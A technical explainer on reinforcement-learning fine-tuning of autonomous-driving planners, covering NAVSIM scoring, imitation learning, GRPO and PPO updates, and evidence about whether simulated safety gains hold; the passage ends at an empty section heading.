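# Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of driving planners in non-reactive simulators

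## Background: planners, imitation and replayed traffic

A driving planner is the part of an automated car's software that computes where the car should be over the next few seconds. Most recent planners are neural networks trained to imitate recordings of people driving. Researchers now often add a second stage of training, in which the network proposes plans in a simulator, the simulator returns a numerical reward for each plan, and an algorithm shifts the network towards plans with higher rewards. In the simplest of these simulators, the other cars, cyclists and pedestrians repeat movements that a sensor-equipped car recorded on a real street. Engineers call this traffic non-reactive because it does not respond to the simulated car. For example, a driver behind the simulated car will never brake for it.

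*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "post-training" to mean any refinement after the imitation stage. Reinforcement learning is one of four families of methods in the survey. The others are distillation from a teacher model, learning from pairs of better and worse plans, and selection among candidate plans while the car drives.

### What a planner receives and outputs

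Engineers traditionally split driving into separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. An end-to-end planner replaces most of these modules with a single network. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to ALVINN, a 1980s network that turned images of the road into steering commands. Many current planners instead output a path with times attached, and a separate controller works out the steering and acceleration needed to follow it.

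Many fine-tuned planners are evaluated on the NAVSIM benchmark. *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) lists the planner's inputs: images from eight cameras, an optional point cloud merged from five lidars (laser range scanners), and the car's own speed and acceleration, each for the present moment and three earlier ones half a second apart. The planner also gets a one-word direction, which is "left" or "right" if the route 20 metres ahead lies more than 2 metres to that side, and "straight" otherwise. It outputs a four-second trajectory, commonly eight waypoints half a second apart, each with a position and a heading.

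Other planners receive a map and a list of boxes instead of images. The boxes give the position, size and speed of every nearby road user, so these planners avoid perception errors. Their main test bed is nuPlan, a collection of 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes the dataset and its simulator. NAVSIM draws its scenes from the same recordings.

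### Imitation learning and compounding error

Imitation learning treats driving as a prediction problem. The training data consist of N recorded moments, each with an observation oᵢ and the trajectory yᵢ that the human then drove. Training adjusts a network π to minimize the average loss (1/N) Σ L(yᵢ, π(oᵢ)), where L measures the distance between the human's trajectory and the network's. TransFuser, a common baseline, uses the sum of absolute differences between the two trajectories as L and trains in about a day on one graphics processor.

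Distance from a human trajectory is a crude measure of driving quality. Yang and colleagues point out that two plans can be equally far from the human's even if one is smooth and the other brakes and accelerates hard for no reason. A safe plan that passes a parked van a little later than the human did also counts as an error.

A more serious problem appears once the planner drives, because its training data contain only situations that human drivers got into. If the planner steers slightly too far left, the car reaches a position that few human drivers were ever in, since they would have corrected earlier. The network's output is a little worse there, which takes the car even further from the situations in the training data. Textbooks such as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) call the mismatch between training situations and visited situations covariate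 shift, and the resulting growth of mistakes compounding error.

The classic bound on the damage from a planner's errors assumes that the planner errs with probability ε at each step while on familiar ground and, in the worst case, never recovers from its first error. A first error at step t of a T-step run then spoils the remaining T − t steps. Summed over the run, the expected number of spoiled steps is of order T²ε, the figure in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021), whereas a planner that recovered at once would accumulate only Tε. For a 15-second drive with ten plans a second and an error probability of one in a thousand, that is about 11 spoiled steps compared with 0.15.

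Newer theory is more pessimistic about imitation in continuous control. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even in a stable system that recovers from small disturbances on its own. The problem is milder when the set of actions is finite. In that case, a change of loss function may be enough to fix it, according to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), but that result does not carry over to continuous control. However, *Pitfalls* also reports that demonstrations with good coverage of off-course states avoid the exponential growth.

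nuPlan's own baselines show the effect. UrbanDriver, an imitation-trained network, scored 0.90 out of 1 for closeness to the human trajectory when it planned from recorded states. A hand-written rule that follows the lane centre and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead scored 0.30. When each planner drove from the states its own driving produced, among replayed traffic, the rule scored 0.73 and the network 0.68. The two tests use different scales, so the network's drop from 0.90 to 0.68 doesn't measure how much its errors compounded. The reversal in ranking is stronger evidence, and Karnchanachari and colleagues attribute it to the network's trouble with situations absent from its training data.

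One old remedy is DAgger, introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). The learner acts, an expert labels each state the learner reached with the correct action, and these labels join the training set for the next round. Getting the labels is easy in a kart-racing video game, one of the paper's test cases, but on a road a person or a rule must supply the correct action for a drive that never took place. *Lao Siji* (2026) uses a rule to do this for openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. It trains over five rounds of driving and relabelling. Part of each new target restores the recorded human's speed, because the original model's plan slows towards a standstill when the model drives on its own output.

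### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning trains a planner using scores for its actions, so it doesn't need to be given the correct action for each situation. The *state* is the complete situation at one moment, including the road, the traffic lights, and the position and speed of every road user. The planner usually receives only a partial view of it through its sensors. The *action* is what the planner does, which here is the trajectory it outputs. The *reward* is a number that measures how good that action was in that state. The *policy* is the rule that maps what the planner receives to an action, so in this field "policy" and "planner" mean the same network. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over a run. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) contrasts this objective with imitation, which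 minimises the distance to an expert and does not account for where an action leads. In reinforcement learning, a simulator supplies the rule that determines the next state from the current state and action, and any mistake in that rule becomes part of what the policy learns.

### Four ways to simulate traffic

Simulators differ in how often the planner plans, what input it receives each time, and whether other road users respond to it. Four combinations matter here.

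In single-plan scoring with log replay, the planner plans once from a recorded moment, and the simulator carries out that plan to the end and scores it. Log replay means that the other road users follow their recorded tracks. NAVSIM works this way because a second plan would need camera images from the simulated car's new position, and none were recorded there.

**Repeated replanning with log replay, on maps and boxes.** In nuPlan's non-reactive mode, the planner replans ten times a second, normally for 15 seconds. Boxes are only coordinates, so the simulator can recompute them from any position with almost no computation. The car's earlier errors now affect the situations it must plan for, but the surrounding traffic still follows its recorded paths and doesn't react to the car.

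**Repeated replanning with log replay, on rendered images.** Camera-based planners can replan too if software renders the views missing from the recording. *DriveE2E* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) recreates 15 Beijing intersections in CARLA, a simulator with game-style graphics, and fills them with 800 scenarios taken from roadside cameras. The researchers deliberately kept the traffic on its recorded tracks because, they write, making every vehicle respond would have made large-scale testing impractical, and the available models of responsive drivers behave unstably in dense intersections. AlpaSim, the simulator used for most of *Lao Siji*'s training, gets its images from neural reconstructions of real streets instead of hand-built scenery.

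**Repeated replanning with reactive traffic.** Here the movements of other vehicles depend on the car. In nuPlan's reactive mode they obey the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula from traffic physics that sets a vehicle's acceleration from its speed v, its gap s to the vehicle ahead and the speed Δv at which it is closing that gap:

acceleration = a · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²], with s\* = s₀ + v·T + v·Δv / (2√(ab))

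Under the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a vehicle speeds up towards a target speed v₀ and accelerates less as the gap to the vehicle ahead shrinks towards the desired gap s\*. The other constants are its maximum acceleration a, comfortable braking b, minimum gap s₀ and following time T. With the default settings of nuPlan's own IDM planner (s₀ of 1 metre, T of 1.5 seconds), a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second behind another at the same speed has a desired gap of 16 metres. IDM controls only speed. The simulated vehicles keep to the lane centre, and nuPlan still replays pedestrians and cyclists, whose behaviour Karnchanachari and colleagues considered too hard to model. Camera-based planners can also be tested in reactive traffic, in the CARLA benchmark Bench2Drive and in HUGSIM. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) uses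 HUGSIM as a second test for planners trained on NAVSIM data.

| Arrangement | Example | Planning | Planner's input | Other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-plan scoring | NAVSIM (first version) | Once, for 4 s | Recorded images | Replayed |
| Repeated replanning on boxes | nuPlan, non-reactive mode | 10 times a second | Map and boxes | Replayed |
| Repeated replanning on rendered images | DriveE2E | Throughout the drive | Rendered images | Replayed |
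| Repeated replanning with reactive traffic | nuPlan, reactive mode; Bench2Drive; HUGSIM | Throughout the drive | Boxes or rendered images | Respond to the car |

Every row in the table except the last is non-reactive in the usual sense that other road users do not respond to the planner. *NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, uses the word more strictly to mean that the policy and the environment do not influence each other at all, so the planner receives nothing new after its first observation. By that standard, nuPlan's "non-reactive" mode would not count as non-reactive.

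Papers use the term "open-loop" even less consistently. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) built NAVSIM's second version, with IDM vehicles and an extended score, and class the first version as open-loop in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*. Yang and colleagues and *MindDrive* (2025) also class it as open-loop. But *MOJITO* (2026) describes its NAVSIM test as a "non-reactive closed-loop setting", and Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FlowR2A*, call the same procedure "closed-loop log-replay simulation".

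Papers define "open-loop" and "closed-loop" differently, and NAVSIM can fit either term. Karnchanachari and colleagues call a simulation open-loop if the car replays its recorded drive, and closed-loop if the car's own actions can take it off the recording. NAVSIM is closed-loop in this sense, because the car follows the planner's plan instead of the recording. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), a study of a rival benchmark, calls a test open-loop if the model never has to face the consequences of its own actions, which is true of a NAVSIM planner. NAVSIM does contain a feedback loop, in which the controller that follows the plan corrects itself against the simulated car's position at every step, but the planner is outside that loop. "Closed-loop" also doesn't specify whether traffic reacts to the car, since Yu and colleagues use it for a benchmark in which none does. "Single-plan scoring" and "repeated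 replanning" are clumsier terms, but they make clear what the planner had to do.

### One NAVSIM evaluation, step by step

The test begins at a recorded moment, such as when a car is approaching a junction where the route turns left. The planner receives the images, the car's speed and the word "left", and returns a four-second trajectory that it cannot revise during the test.

The simulator's execution interface then turns the requested path into motion. It first interpolates the waypoints to one every tenth of a second. A tracking controller called a linear-quadratic regulator then computes steering and acceleration that keep the car close to the path without violent inputs. A kinematic bicycle model, which treats the two front wheels as one and the two rear wheels as one and leaves out tyre slip, computes the resulting motion. This produces 41 simulated states. The scorer uses those states,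 not the waypoints, so a plan that no car could follow is scored on the motion the controller produced from it.

Meanwhile the other road users advance along their recorded tracks, which the dataset stores twice a second and the simulator fills in to ten. Software then compares the car's outline with their boxes and with the map, and computes five subscores. Together they make the Predictive Driver Model Score, or PDM Score:

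**PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12**

- **NC** (no at-fault collision) is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits a static object such as a traffic cone, and 0 if it hits a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian. The car is at fault when it runs into anything with its front, when it hits something stationary, and in side collisions while it is in an intersection or straddles lanes. A recorded car that drives into its rear does not count, since the recorded driver had no chance to brake.
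- **DAC** (drivable area compliance) is 0 if any corner of the car leaves the lanes, intersections and parking areas on the map, and otherwise 1.
- **EP** (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route divided by an estimate of how far the car could safely have gone, capped at 1. The estimate comes from PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner with access to the map and everyone's true position.
- **TTC** (time to collision) is 0 if at any step the car, continuing straight at its current speed, would hit somebody within 0.9 seconds, and otherwise 1. It does not count certain cases, such as vehicles behind the car.
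- **C** (comfort) is 1 if acceleration, jerk and similar quantities all stay within limits derived from human driving, and otherwise 0.

Suppose the car turns left but covers only 80 per cent of the reference distance. EP is 0.8, the other terms are 1, and the score is (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.917. If the car also passes so close behind another car that TTC fails, the score drops to (4 + 0 + 2)/12, or 0.5. If one corner clips the kerb, DAC is 0 and so is the whole score. A car that stands still without obstructing anyone while the reference planner moves off scores 7/12, or 0.583.

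A planner's published PDMS is an average over many scenes, usually on a scale of 0 to 100, so a higher score does not show which part of the driving improved. A one-point gain can mean that one scene in a hundred went from a crash to a perfect score, or that the car covered 2.4 per cent more of the reference distance in every clean scene and crashed as often as before.

The standard test set, navtest, has about 12,000 scenes. *NAVSIM* excludes scenes in which a car holding its speed and heading would score above 80, because most recorded driving is that easy. It also excludes scenes in which the human scored below 80, since those scores mostly come from faulty labels. On the remaining scenes, the constant-speed car scores 20.6, a network that receives only the car's own motion and the direction word scores 65.6, and TransFuser scores 84.0. By 2026 Li and colleagues had reached 92.8. The human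 drivers score 94.8. They caused no collisions and never left the road, and nearly all the points they lost were for EP, because they drove less far than the rule-based reference. Three training runs of TransFuser with different random seeds scored 83.3, 84.0 and 84.4, so a half-point gain from a single run is weak evidence of improvement.

NAVSIM also evaluates a planner on only four seconds of a single plan. *BLUE* (2026) reports NAVSIM results with the caveat that the test does not model long-term interaction or compounding errors, and *NAVSIM* acknowledges that a high PDMS does not necessarily mean a high score under repeated replanning. However, Cao and colleagues compared 83 planners and found a correlation of 0.83 between a single-plan score closely related to PDMS and nuPlan's score for repeated replanning. Closeness to the human trajectory had almost no correlation with the nuPlan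 score. But the planners ranged from constant-speed baselines to the best rule-based planners, a much wider range of quality than the few points that separate one fine-tuned network from the next, and the learned planners had been trained by imitation, without using the score as a reward.

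## How reward fine-tuning changes an imitation-trained planner

Reward fine-tuning uses a score such as PDMS to train the planner as well as to test it. It compares different plans for the same scene, so the planner must be able to produce more than one. TransFuser outputs a single trajectory, so there is nothing to compare unless someone adds noise to it. Most fine-tuned planners instead represent a probability distribution π(y | o) over plans y given an observation o, and sampling from it repeatedly gives a variety of plans.

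Token-based planners write a trajectory as a string of symbols, much as a language model writes a sentence. *DriveFine* (Dang, Ang and colleagues, 2026) divides the range from −100 to +100 metres into 4,000 steps of 5 centimetres, and its network assigns a probability to every step for each coordinate. Diffusion planners start from random noise and remove it in several rounds until a trajectory remains. Different starting noise leads to a different plan.

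### The objective

Fine-tuning looks for the network weights θ that maximise

**J(θ) = E[R(o, y)] − β · E[KL(π_θ(· | o) ‖ π_ref(· | o))]**

The first term is the expected reward. The observation o comes from a recorded scene, the plan y comes from the planner itself, and R is the simulator's score for that plan. On NAVSIM, R is usually PDMS or its extended version, though some researchers also reward closeness to the path the human drove.

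In the second term, π_ref is a frozen copy of the planner made after imitation learning, before fine-tuning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the fine-tuned planner has moved from that copy. It is the average of log(π_θ(y | o) / π_ref(y | o)) over plans that the fine-tuned planner produces, and it is zero when the two planners behave identically. The weight β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

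Suppose the imitation-trained planner waits at a junction half the time and goes half the time, and fine-tuning makes it go 90 per cent of the time. The divergence is 0.9·ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.37. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.037, so the change improves the fine-tuning objective only if it raises the average PDMS in that scene by more than 3.7 points out of 100.

The best trade-off for a given scene has a closed form:

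π\*(y | o) ∝ π_ref(y | o) · exp(R(o, y) / β)

The optimal fine-tuned planner multiplies each plan's old probability by a factor that grows with the plan's score. For two plans that score 0.917 and 0.5, this multiplies the odds of the better plan against the worse one by about 65 when β is 0.1, but by only 1.5 when β is 1. A plan that had zero probability under the imitation-trained planner still has zero probability, whatever its score.

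Yang and colleagues write the objective more generally, allowing any regularising term in place of the KL divergence, and treat that term as optional. *FocusDrive* (2026) uses the standard KL penalty. Its planner generates some reasoning before its waypoints, and the penalty keeps both close to those of the frozen planner from the supervised stage. The penalty depends on the size of the departure from the frozen planner, not on whether the departure improves the driving or exploits a mistake in R.

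### From scores to updates: PPO and GRPO

The simulator's score has no useful gradient for a training algorithm to follow. PDMS drops to zero when one corner of the car crosses the edge of the road, and small movements that don't cross the edge make no difference to this penalty. Policy-gradient methods avoid this problem by adjusting the probabilities of plans instead of the plans' coordinates. They raise log π_θ(y | o) for plans that scored better than expected and lower it for plans that scored worse. The difference between the score and the expected score is the *advantage*, A. Without subtracting the expected score, training would push up the probability of every plan with a positive score, and the planner would learn much more slowly which plans to prefer.

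Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) gets the expectation from a second network, the value network, which learns to predict the score the planner will get from a given situation. If the value network predicts 0.6 for a scene and the plan scores 0.917, the advantage is +0.317. PPO also restricts how far one batch of plans can move the planner. It computes the ratio ρ = π_θ(y | o) / π_old(y | o), where π_old is the planner that produced the batch, and maximises

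min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

With ε at 0.2, a typical value, the update stops raising a good plan's probability once it reaches 1.2 times its value when the plan was sampled, and stops lowering a bad plan's probability once it falls to 0.8 times that value. The clip has no effect on the first update after sampling, when the probability ratio is still 1. It matters when the algorithm reuses a batch for several updates, because the scores then come from a slightly earlier version of the planner. Clipping is separate from the KL penalty. It compares the planner with its own recent version, so many small clipped updates can still add up to a planner very different from the imitation-trained one.

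Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which came from language-model training, drops the value network. The planner proposes a group of plans for one scene, the simulator scores them all, and the group's average serves as the expected score. *FactorDrive* (2026) cites lower computational overhead as the advantage. A value network adds little in single-plan scoring anyway, because the planner acts once and there is no later stage of the drive to predict. The network would only estimate the average score for the scene, which GRPO estimates by running the simulator a few more times. These extra runs take little compute when traffic is replayed from recorded boxes.

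Researchers combine parts of different algorithms. Dang and colleagues, for example, use PPO's clipping and the KL penalty with GRPO's group average. They also train a second part of their network to correct finished plans. For this part, they replace the group average with the score of the uncorrected plan, so a correction gets a positive advantage if it scores higher than the plan it started from.

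### A GRPO step on four plans

For the left turn in the earlier NAVSIM example, the planner might propose four plans: two clean turns that score 0.917 each, one that passes too close behind another car and scores 0.5, and one that clips the kerb and scores 0.

The mean is 0.583 and the standard deviation is 0.377. GRPO subtracts the mean from each score and divides by the standard deviation, so the first plan has an advantage of (0.917 − 0.583) / 0.377 = +0.88.

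Suppose the planner chooses among exactly five plans in this scene and gives each a probability of 20 per cent. The fifth plan would have scored a perfect 1, but it was not sampled this round. The network stores a number z for each plan and makes the plan's probability proportional to e^z. The update changes a sampled plan's z in proportion to its advantage. With a step size of 0.2 and no KL penalty, the probabilities change as follows.

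| Plan | Score | Advantage | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean turn | 0.917 | +0.88 | 20% | 23.5% |
| Passes too close behind a car | 0.5 | −0.22 | 20% | 18.8% |
| Clips the kerb | 0 | −1.55 | 20% | 14.5% |
| Another clean turn | 0.917 | +0.88 | 20% | 23.5% |
| Perfect turn, not sampled | (1) | none | 20% | 19.7% |

The perfect plan's z does not change, because the four advantages add up to zero, but the plan loses a little probability to the plans that gained. It may be drawn in a later round and gain then. But if the planner gives it one chance in 10,000, the chance of drawing it at least once is only 0.8 per cent with eight samples per scene and ten passes through the data.

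Real networks are less rigid than this table because one set of weights produces all plans in all scenes. Reinforcing a plan therefore also makes similar plans more likely, and a planner can reach a new plan gradually through small variations that each score a little better. It can't jump from waiting behind a parked van to driving around it if it never proposes anything in between. Yang and colleagues consider this a basic limit of the method, since planners trained only by imitation tend to stay close to the demonstrations. Some systems deliberately widen the range of plans. DIAL, for example, gives the planner a list of intentions and samples plans for each.

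A plan's advantage depends on the other plans sampled for the same scene. If the other three plans crashed, the plan that scored 0.5 would have an advantage of +1.73, and GRPO would make it more likely. If all four plans score the same, every advantage is zero and the planner learns nothing from the scene. Yang and colleagues report that this happens often in routine scenes, where every sampled plan is close to perfect.

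Dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate small differences between plans. Suppose that in an easy scene three plans score 0.95 and a fourth, which covers slightly less distance, scores 0.94. The standard deviation is so small that the slower plan's advantage is −1.73, and GRPO pushes harder against this trivial loss of progress than against clipping the kerb in the other scene. Dang and colleagues leave out the division. The slower plan's advantage is then −0.0075 and the kerb-clipping plan's is −0.583, so GRPO pushes much harder against the more serious error.

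### ReCogDrive

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) released the weights of ReCogDrive, a camera-based planner, from before and after reward fine-tuning, so others can measure what that stage changed. They built the planner at Huazhong University of Science and Technology and the carmaker Xiaomi EV. It combines a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, with a small diffusion planner of 35 million parameters.

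Training has three stages. The vision-language model first learns from about 3.1 million questions and answers about driving scenes, drawn from 12 public datasets and from NAVSIM recordings that another model annotated. After this stage it can write a trajectory as text. The diffusion planner then learns by imitation for 200 passes through the data. It learns to remove noise added to human trajectories, using the vision-language model's internal representation of the scene. Reward fine-tuning comes last and takes ten passes.

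A diffusion planner poses a problem for GRPO. The algorithm needs the probability of each plan, and a diffusion planner has no simple formula for the probability of its final trajectory. It does have one for every round of noise removal. In round k the network looks at the current noisy trajectory x_k, computes a mean μ_θ(x_k, o), and draws the next version x_{k−1} from a normal distribution around that mean. ReCogDrive's fine-tuning treats each round as a separate action with a known probability. One update goes like this:

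1. The planner produces a group of trajectories for a recorded scene and stores every intermediate version.
2. The simulator runs only the finished trajectories, with replayed traffic, and returns their PDMS.
3. Comparison within the group gives each trajectory one advantage.
4. That advantage applies to all rounds that led to the trajectory. If it is positive, the update moves the mean in each round towards the version that the planner happened to draw. If it is negative, the mean moves away.

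The earliest rounds, when a trajectory is still mostly noise, may have little effect on whether it scores well. ReCogDrive therefore gives early rounds less weight, with a discount factor of 0.6 per round. In a chain of five rounds, the first would count about 0.13 times as much as the last. ReCogDrive also sets a lower limit on the random spread in each round, because otherwise the planner's samples would be nearly identical and their scores would hardly differ.

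ReCogDrive's settings include no KL penalty. An added imitation loss instead keeps the planner close to its imitation-trained behavior. With a loss weight of 0.01, the planner scored 89.6. At 0.1 it stayed too close to imitation and scored 88.6. At 0.001 training collapsed and the score fell to 85.9, from 86.8 before fine-tuning. Too weak an imitation loss can therefore lower the same score the planner is being trained to raise. The discount factor made less difference. Values from 0.5 to 1 gave scores between 88.5 and 89.6, a range no wider than the one between TransFuser's three random seeds.

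The 2025 ablation adds the stages one at a time. A vision-language model trained only on NAVSIM trajectories scored 83.3. Training on driving questions added 2.9 points, the diffusion planner added 0.6, and reward fine-tuning added 2.8, bringing the score to 89.6.

The gain from fine-tuning is larger in the latest version. Li, Xiong and colleagues report an increase from 86.5 to 90.8 for the 2-billion-parameter model and from 86.5 to 90.4 for the 8-billion-parameter model. In September 2025 they also fixed a bug that had made the stored scoring data for training inconsistent, but they do not say how much of the improvement comes from the fix.

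The last training stage in *ReCogDrive*, DiffGRPO, is intended to make driving safer and reduce collisions. The subscores are a more direct check of this than the total score. *Keep or Roll Back?* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) ran both released versions of the smaller model on 12,118 navtest scenes. Both totals were 0.4 points lower than the developers reported, so the difference between the two versions was the same.

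| Subscore | Before | After | Scenes where only the "before" version lost points | Scenes where only the "after" version lost points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 98.0 | 98.1 | 101 | 88 |
| Drivable area | 94.6 | 97.6 | 440 | 72 |
| Time to collision | 94.1 | 95.1 | 337 | 216 |
| Progress | 80.4 | 85.8 | – | – |
| Comfort | 100.0 | 100.0 | 5 | 0 |
| **PDMS** | **86.1** | **90.4** | | |
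| Driving direction (not in PDMS) | 98.1 | 96.7 | 31 | 221 |

Fine-tuning mostly taught the planner to stay on the road and drive further. It removed at-fault collisions in 101 scenes and introduced them in 88 others, a difference that chance could easily produce. Compliance with the direction of traffic, which the reward leaves out, got worse. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026) found that fine-tuning lowered the same model's result by 5.11 points on NAVSIM's extended score, which counts driving-direction compliance.

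ReCogDrive's versions show the same pattern. Dang and colleagues list subscores for the version with a PDMS of 89.6, and *EponaX* (2026) lists them for the version with 90.8. From the first to the second, the safety subscores fell slightly, from 98.2 to 97.9 for collisions, from 97.8 to 97.3 for drivable area and from 95.2 to 94.9 for time to collision. The higher total comes from progress, which rose from 83.5 to 87.3. The exact differences deserve little weight, because the two entries may differ in model size and Huang and colleagues measured less progress for the newer version than *EponaX* lists. Still, a planner can reach a record PDMS without improving its safety subscores.

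### Distillation, run-time search and training from scratch

Simulator scores can improve a planner in other ways, and results from one method don't automatically apply to another.

Score distillation uses the simulator to choose examples for further imitation. Huang and colleagues had a planner propose 20 plans for each of 20,000 recorded scenes, then trained it to reproduce the plan with the highest PDMS in each scene. The selected plans averaged 0.965, against 0.887 for the planner's first choices. The loss doesn't use the other 19 plans, whereas GRPO would make the worst of them less likely. In scenes from Boston, which the researchers had kept out of training, the new planner scored between 0.8 and 10.8 points lower than the old one, depending on the learning rate. This is a reason for caution about copying high-scoring plans, but it does not show that GRPO would have done better, because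 the experiment did not test GRPO and started from a planner deliberately given little training data.

Yang and colleagues use "distillation" more broadly, to mean any training on the outputs of a stronger teacher. The teacher can be a larger model, a planner with access to the true positions of road users, or a slowly updated copy of the planner being trained. In most of the systems they review, distillation happens alongside reward fine-tuning and keeps it stable.

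Run-time search leaves the planner's weights unchanged. While the car drives, the planner proposes a set of candidate plans, a function v scores them, and the car follows the highest-scoring one, y\* = argmax v(o, y). The simulator cannot serve as v because it needs a recording of what everyone does in the next four seconds, so v has to be a learned estimate, which can lose much of the benefit. Huang and colleagues trained such a network on true PDMS labels. On scenes from its training cities, the plan it scored highest among the 20 beat the planner's own choice by 1.0 point, although the best available plan was 7.8 points better in the distillation experiment. In Boston, the network's choice was 4.2 points worse than the planner's. Search also takes time that a moving car may not have and, like fine-tuning, is limited to plans that the planner proposes.

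Reinforcement learning from scratch starts with random weights instead of an imitation-trained planner. GRPO with PDMS as the reward would learn very little from this start, because almost every plan would leave the road or hit something, so all plans in a group would score 0 and every advantage would be zero. Systems that learn from scratch need a great deal of simulated driving and rewards that distinguish between degrees of failure. GIGAFLOW, for example, learns by self-play, in which copies of one planner share the road. Training from scratch has no imitation-trained planner to stay close to, so the objective has no KL term and only the reward shapes how human the driving looks.

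Yang and colleagues' survey indicates how common these practices are, although its definition excludes training from scratch. It discusses about forty systems under reinforcement learning and around six each under distillation, learning from pairs of better and worse plans, and run-time refinement, with several systems appearing in more than one category. Most of the reinforcement-learning systems use some form of GRPO. PPO is used mainly when a learned model supplies the reward. IRL-VLA, for example, trains a network to predict NAVSIM's extended score, then uses those predictions as the reward for fine-tuning the planner.

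The survey's results table for NAVSIM and Bench2Drive lists 29 planners. Of these, 21 have a score from the first version of NAVSIM and 11 have a score from Bench2Drive, which uses reactive traffic. Only three have both.

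## Safety gains measured in simulation

The argument that reward fine-tuning makes driving safer has four premises:

1. Fine-tuning raises the planner's score in the simulator.
2. Replayed traffic judges new plans correctly. A plan that would cause a crash among real drivers also causes one among recorded movements, and a plan that would be safe on the road passes.
3. The score still tracks safety after training has optimised it.
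4. The simulator's motion and images match the real car's.

If all four premises are true, a higher simulated score means safer driving, but this conclusion doesn't follow if any of them is false. For example, the first premise would be true and the fourth false if a planner scored higher by using manoeuvres that only the simulated car can perform.

The first premise is the easiest to check, since it takes only a simulator and the planner's weights from before and after fine-tuning. It usually holds for the total score. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) rescored five pairs of released planners on NAVSIM, each with an imitation-trained version and a version trained with rewards. The reward-trained version scored higher in every pair, by 2.6 to 10.8 points out of 100.

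ReCogDrive's total score rose, but its at-fault collisions hardly changed. A stricter test of safety is to check whether collisions and road departures fell while the car still covered as much distance, because a car can also avoid collisions by barely moving.

### Adding a safety reward to imitation

An early large-scale test came from the robotaxi company Waymo. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a planner on human driving and on a safety reward together, instead of one after the other. Their reinforcement-learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, uses two kinds of network. The critic learns Q(s, a), an estimate of the total future reward after action a in state s. The actor is the planner itself, and it outputs steering and acceleration. Training adjusts the actor to maximise

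**E[Q(s, a) + H(π(· | s))] + λ · E_human[log π(a | s)]**

The first expectation covers the planner's own driving in the simulator. H is the entropy of the planner's choices, which is higher when they are more varied. Including it stops the planner from settling on one action too early. The second expectation covers recorded human driving, and it is higher when the planner gives more probability to what the human did. In situations that no human driver reached, this imitation term gives no direct guidance and the reward dominates. The researchers alternated the two, with eight reward updates for each imitation update.

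The reward concerns only distances to vehicles and to the edge of the road:

**R = min(d_car − 1, 0) + clip(−1 − d_edge, −2, 0)**

Here d_car is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle, and d_edge is the distance to the road edge, which is negative while the car is on the road. The clip keeps the second term between −2 and 0. A car that passes 0.4 metres from a parked van, with 0.5 metres of road left on its other side, gets −0.6 for the van and −0.5 for the edge. The reward does not include progress or traffic rules, so the planner had to learn them from the human data.

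The data came from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second runs. A separate model ranked the runs by difficulty, meaning how likely one of Waymo's existing planners was to crash or nearly crash in them. All other road users replayed their recorded movements. Lu and colleagues argue that replay keeps these road users' behaviour human-like, and that the imitation term keeps the car close enough to the recording for the replay to stay realistic. They used short runs to limit how far the car could drift from the recording.

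The table gives the percentage of runs with a collision or a road departure, averaged over three training runs. All four planners trained on the hardest tenth of the data.

| Training method | Hardest 1% of runs | Hardest 10% | All runs | Distance covered, relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 5.79 | 3.45 | 3.64 | 98.1% |
| Imitation with practice in the simulator (MGAIL) | 4.21 | 2.57 | 2.45 | 96.6% |
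| Reward only | 4.33 | 4.11 | 5.60 | 71.1% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.59 | 2.01 | 2.81 | 87.6% |

The paper's headline result is that the combined method had over 38 per cent fewer failures than MGAIL on the hardest runs, with a failure rate of 2.59 per cent compared with 4.21 per cent. That group has about 1,200 test runs, so these rates correspond to roughly 31 and 51 failures. Compared with plain imitation, the reduction on these runs is 55 per cent. On the full mix of runs, the combined method failed slightly more often than MGAIL, but the difference is about as large as the variation between training runs.

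The combined planner also covered nine percentage points less distance than MGAIL. Caution alone can't explain the combined planner's lower failure rate, because the reward-only planner covered even less distance and failed more often. *Imitation Is Not Enough* reports that a small reward for progress significantly increased progress without much loss of safety, but a large one made safety worse.

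The researchers sorted 40 failures of each planner by cause. Side-swipes fell from 16 with MGAIL to 8 with the combined planner, and road departures fell from 8 to 2. Collisions after drifting into another lane or merging badly rose from 0 to 7, which is unsurprising because the reward did not include traffic rules. The combined planner's largest group was 15 collisions in which the car had departed from the recording and a replayed vehicle ran into it, compared with 6 for MGAIL. Excluding these collisions for both planners would bring the reduction in failures on the hardest runs to about 55 per cent, so replayed traffic may have hidden part of the gain. This is a rough estimate, because the sample also includes runs from outside the hardest 1 per cent and real drivers might not have avoided all 15 collisions.

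### Collisions in reconstructed streets

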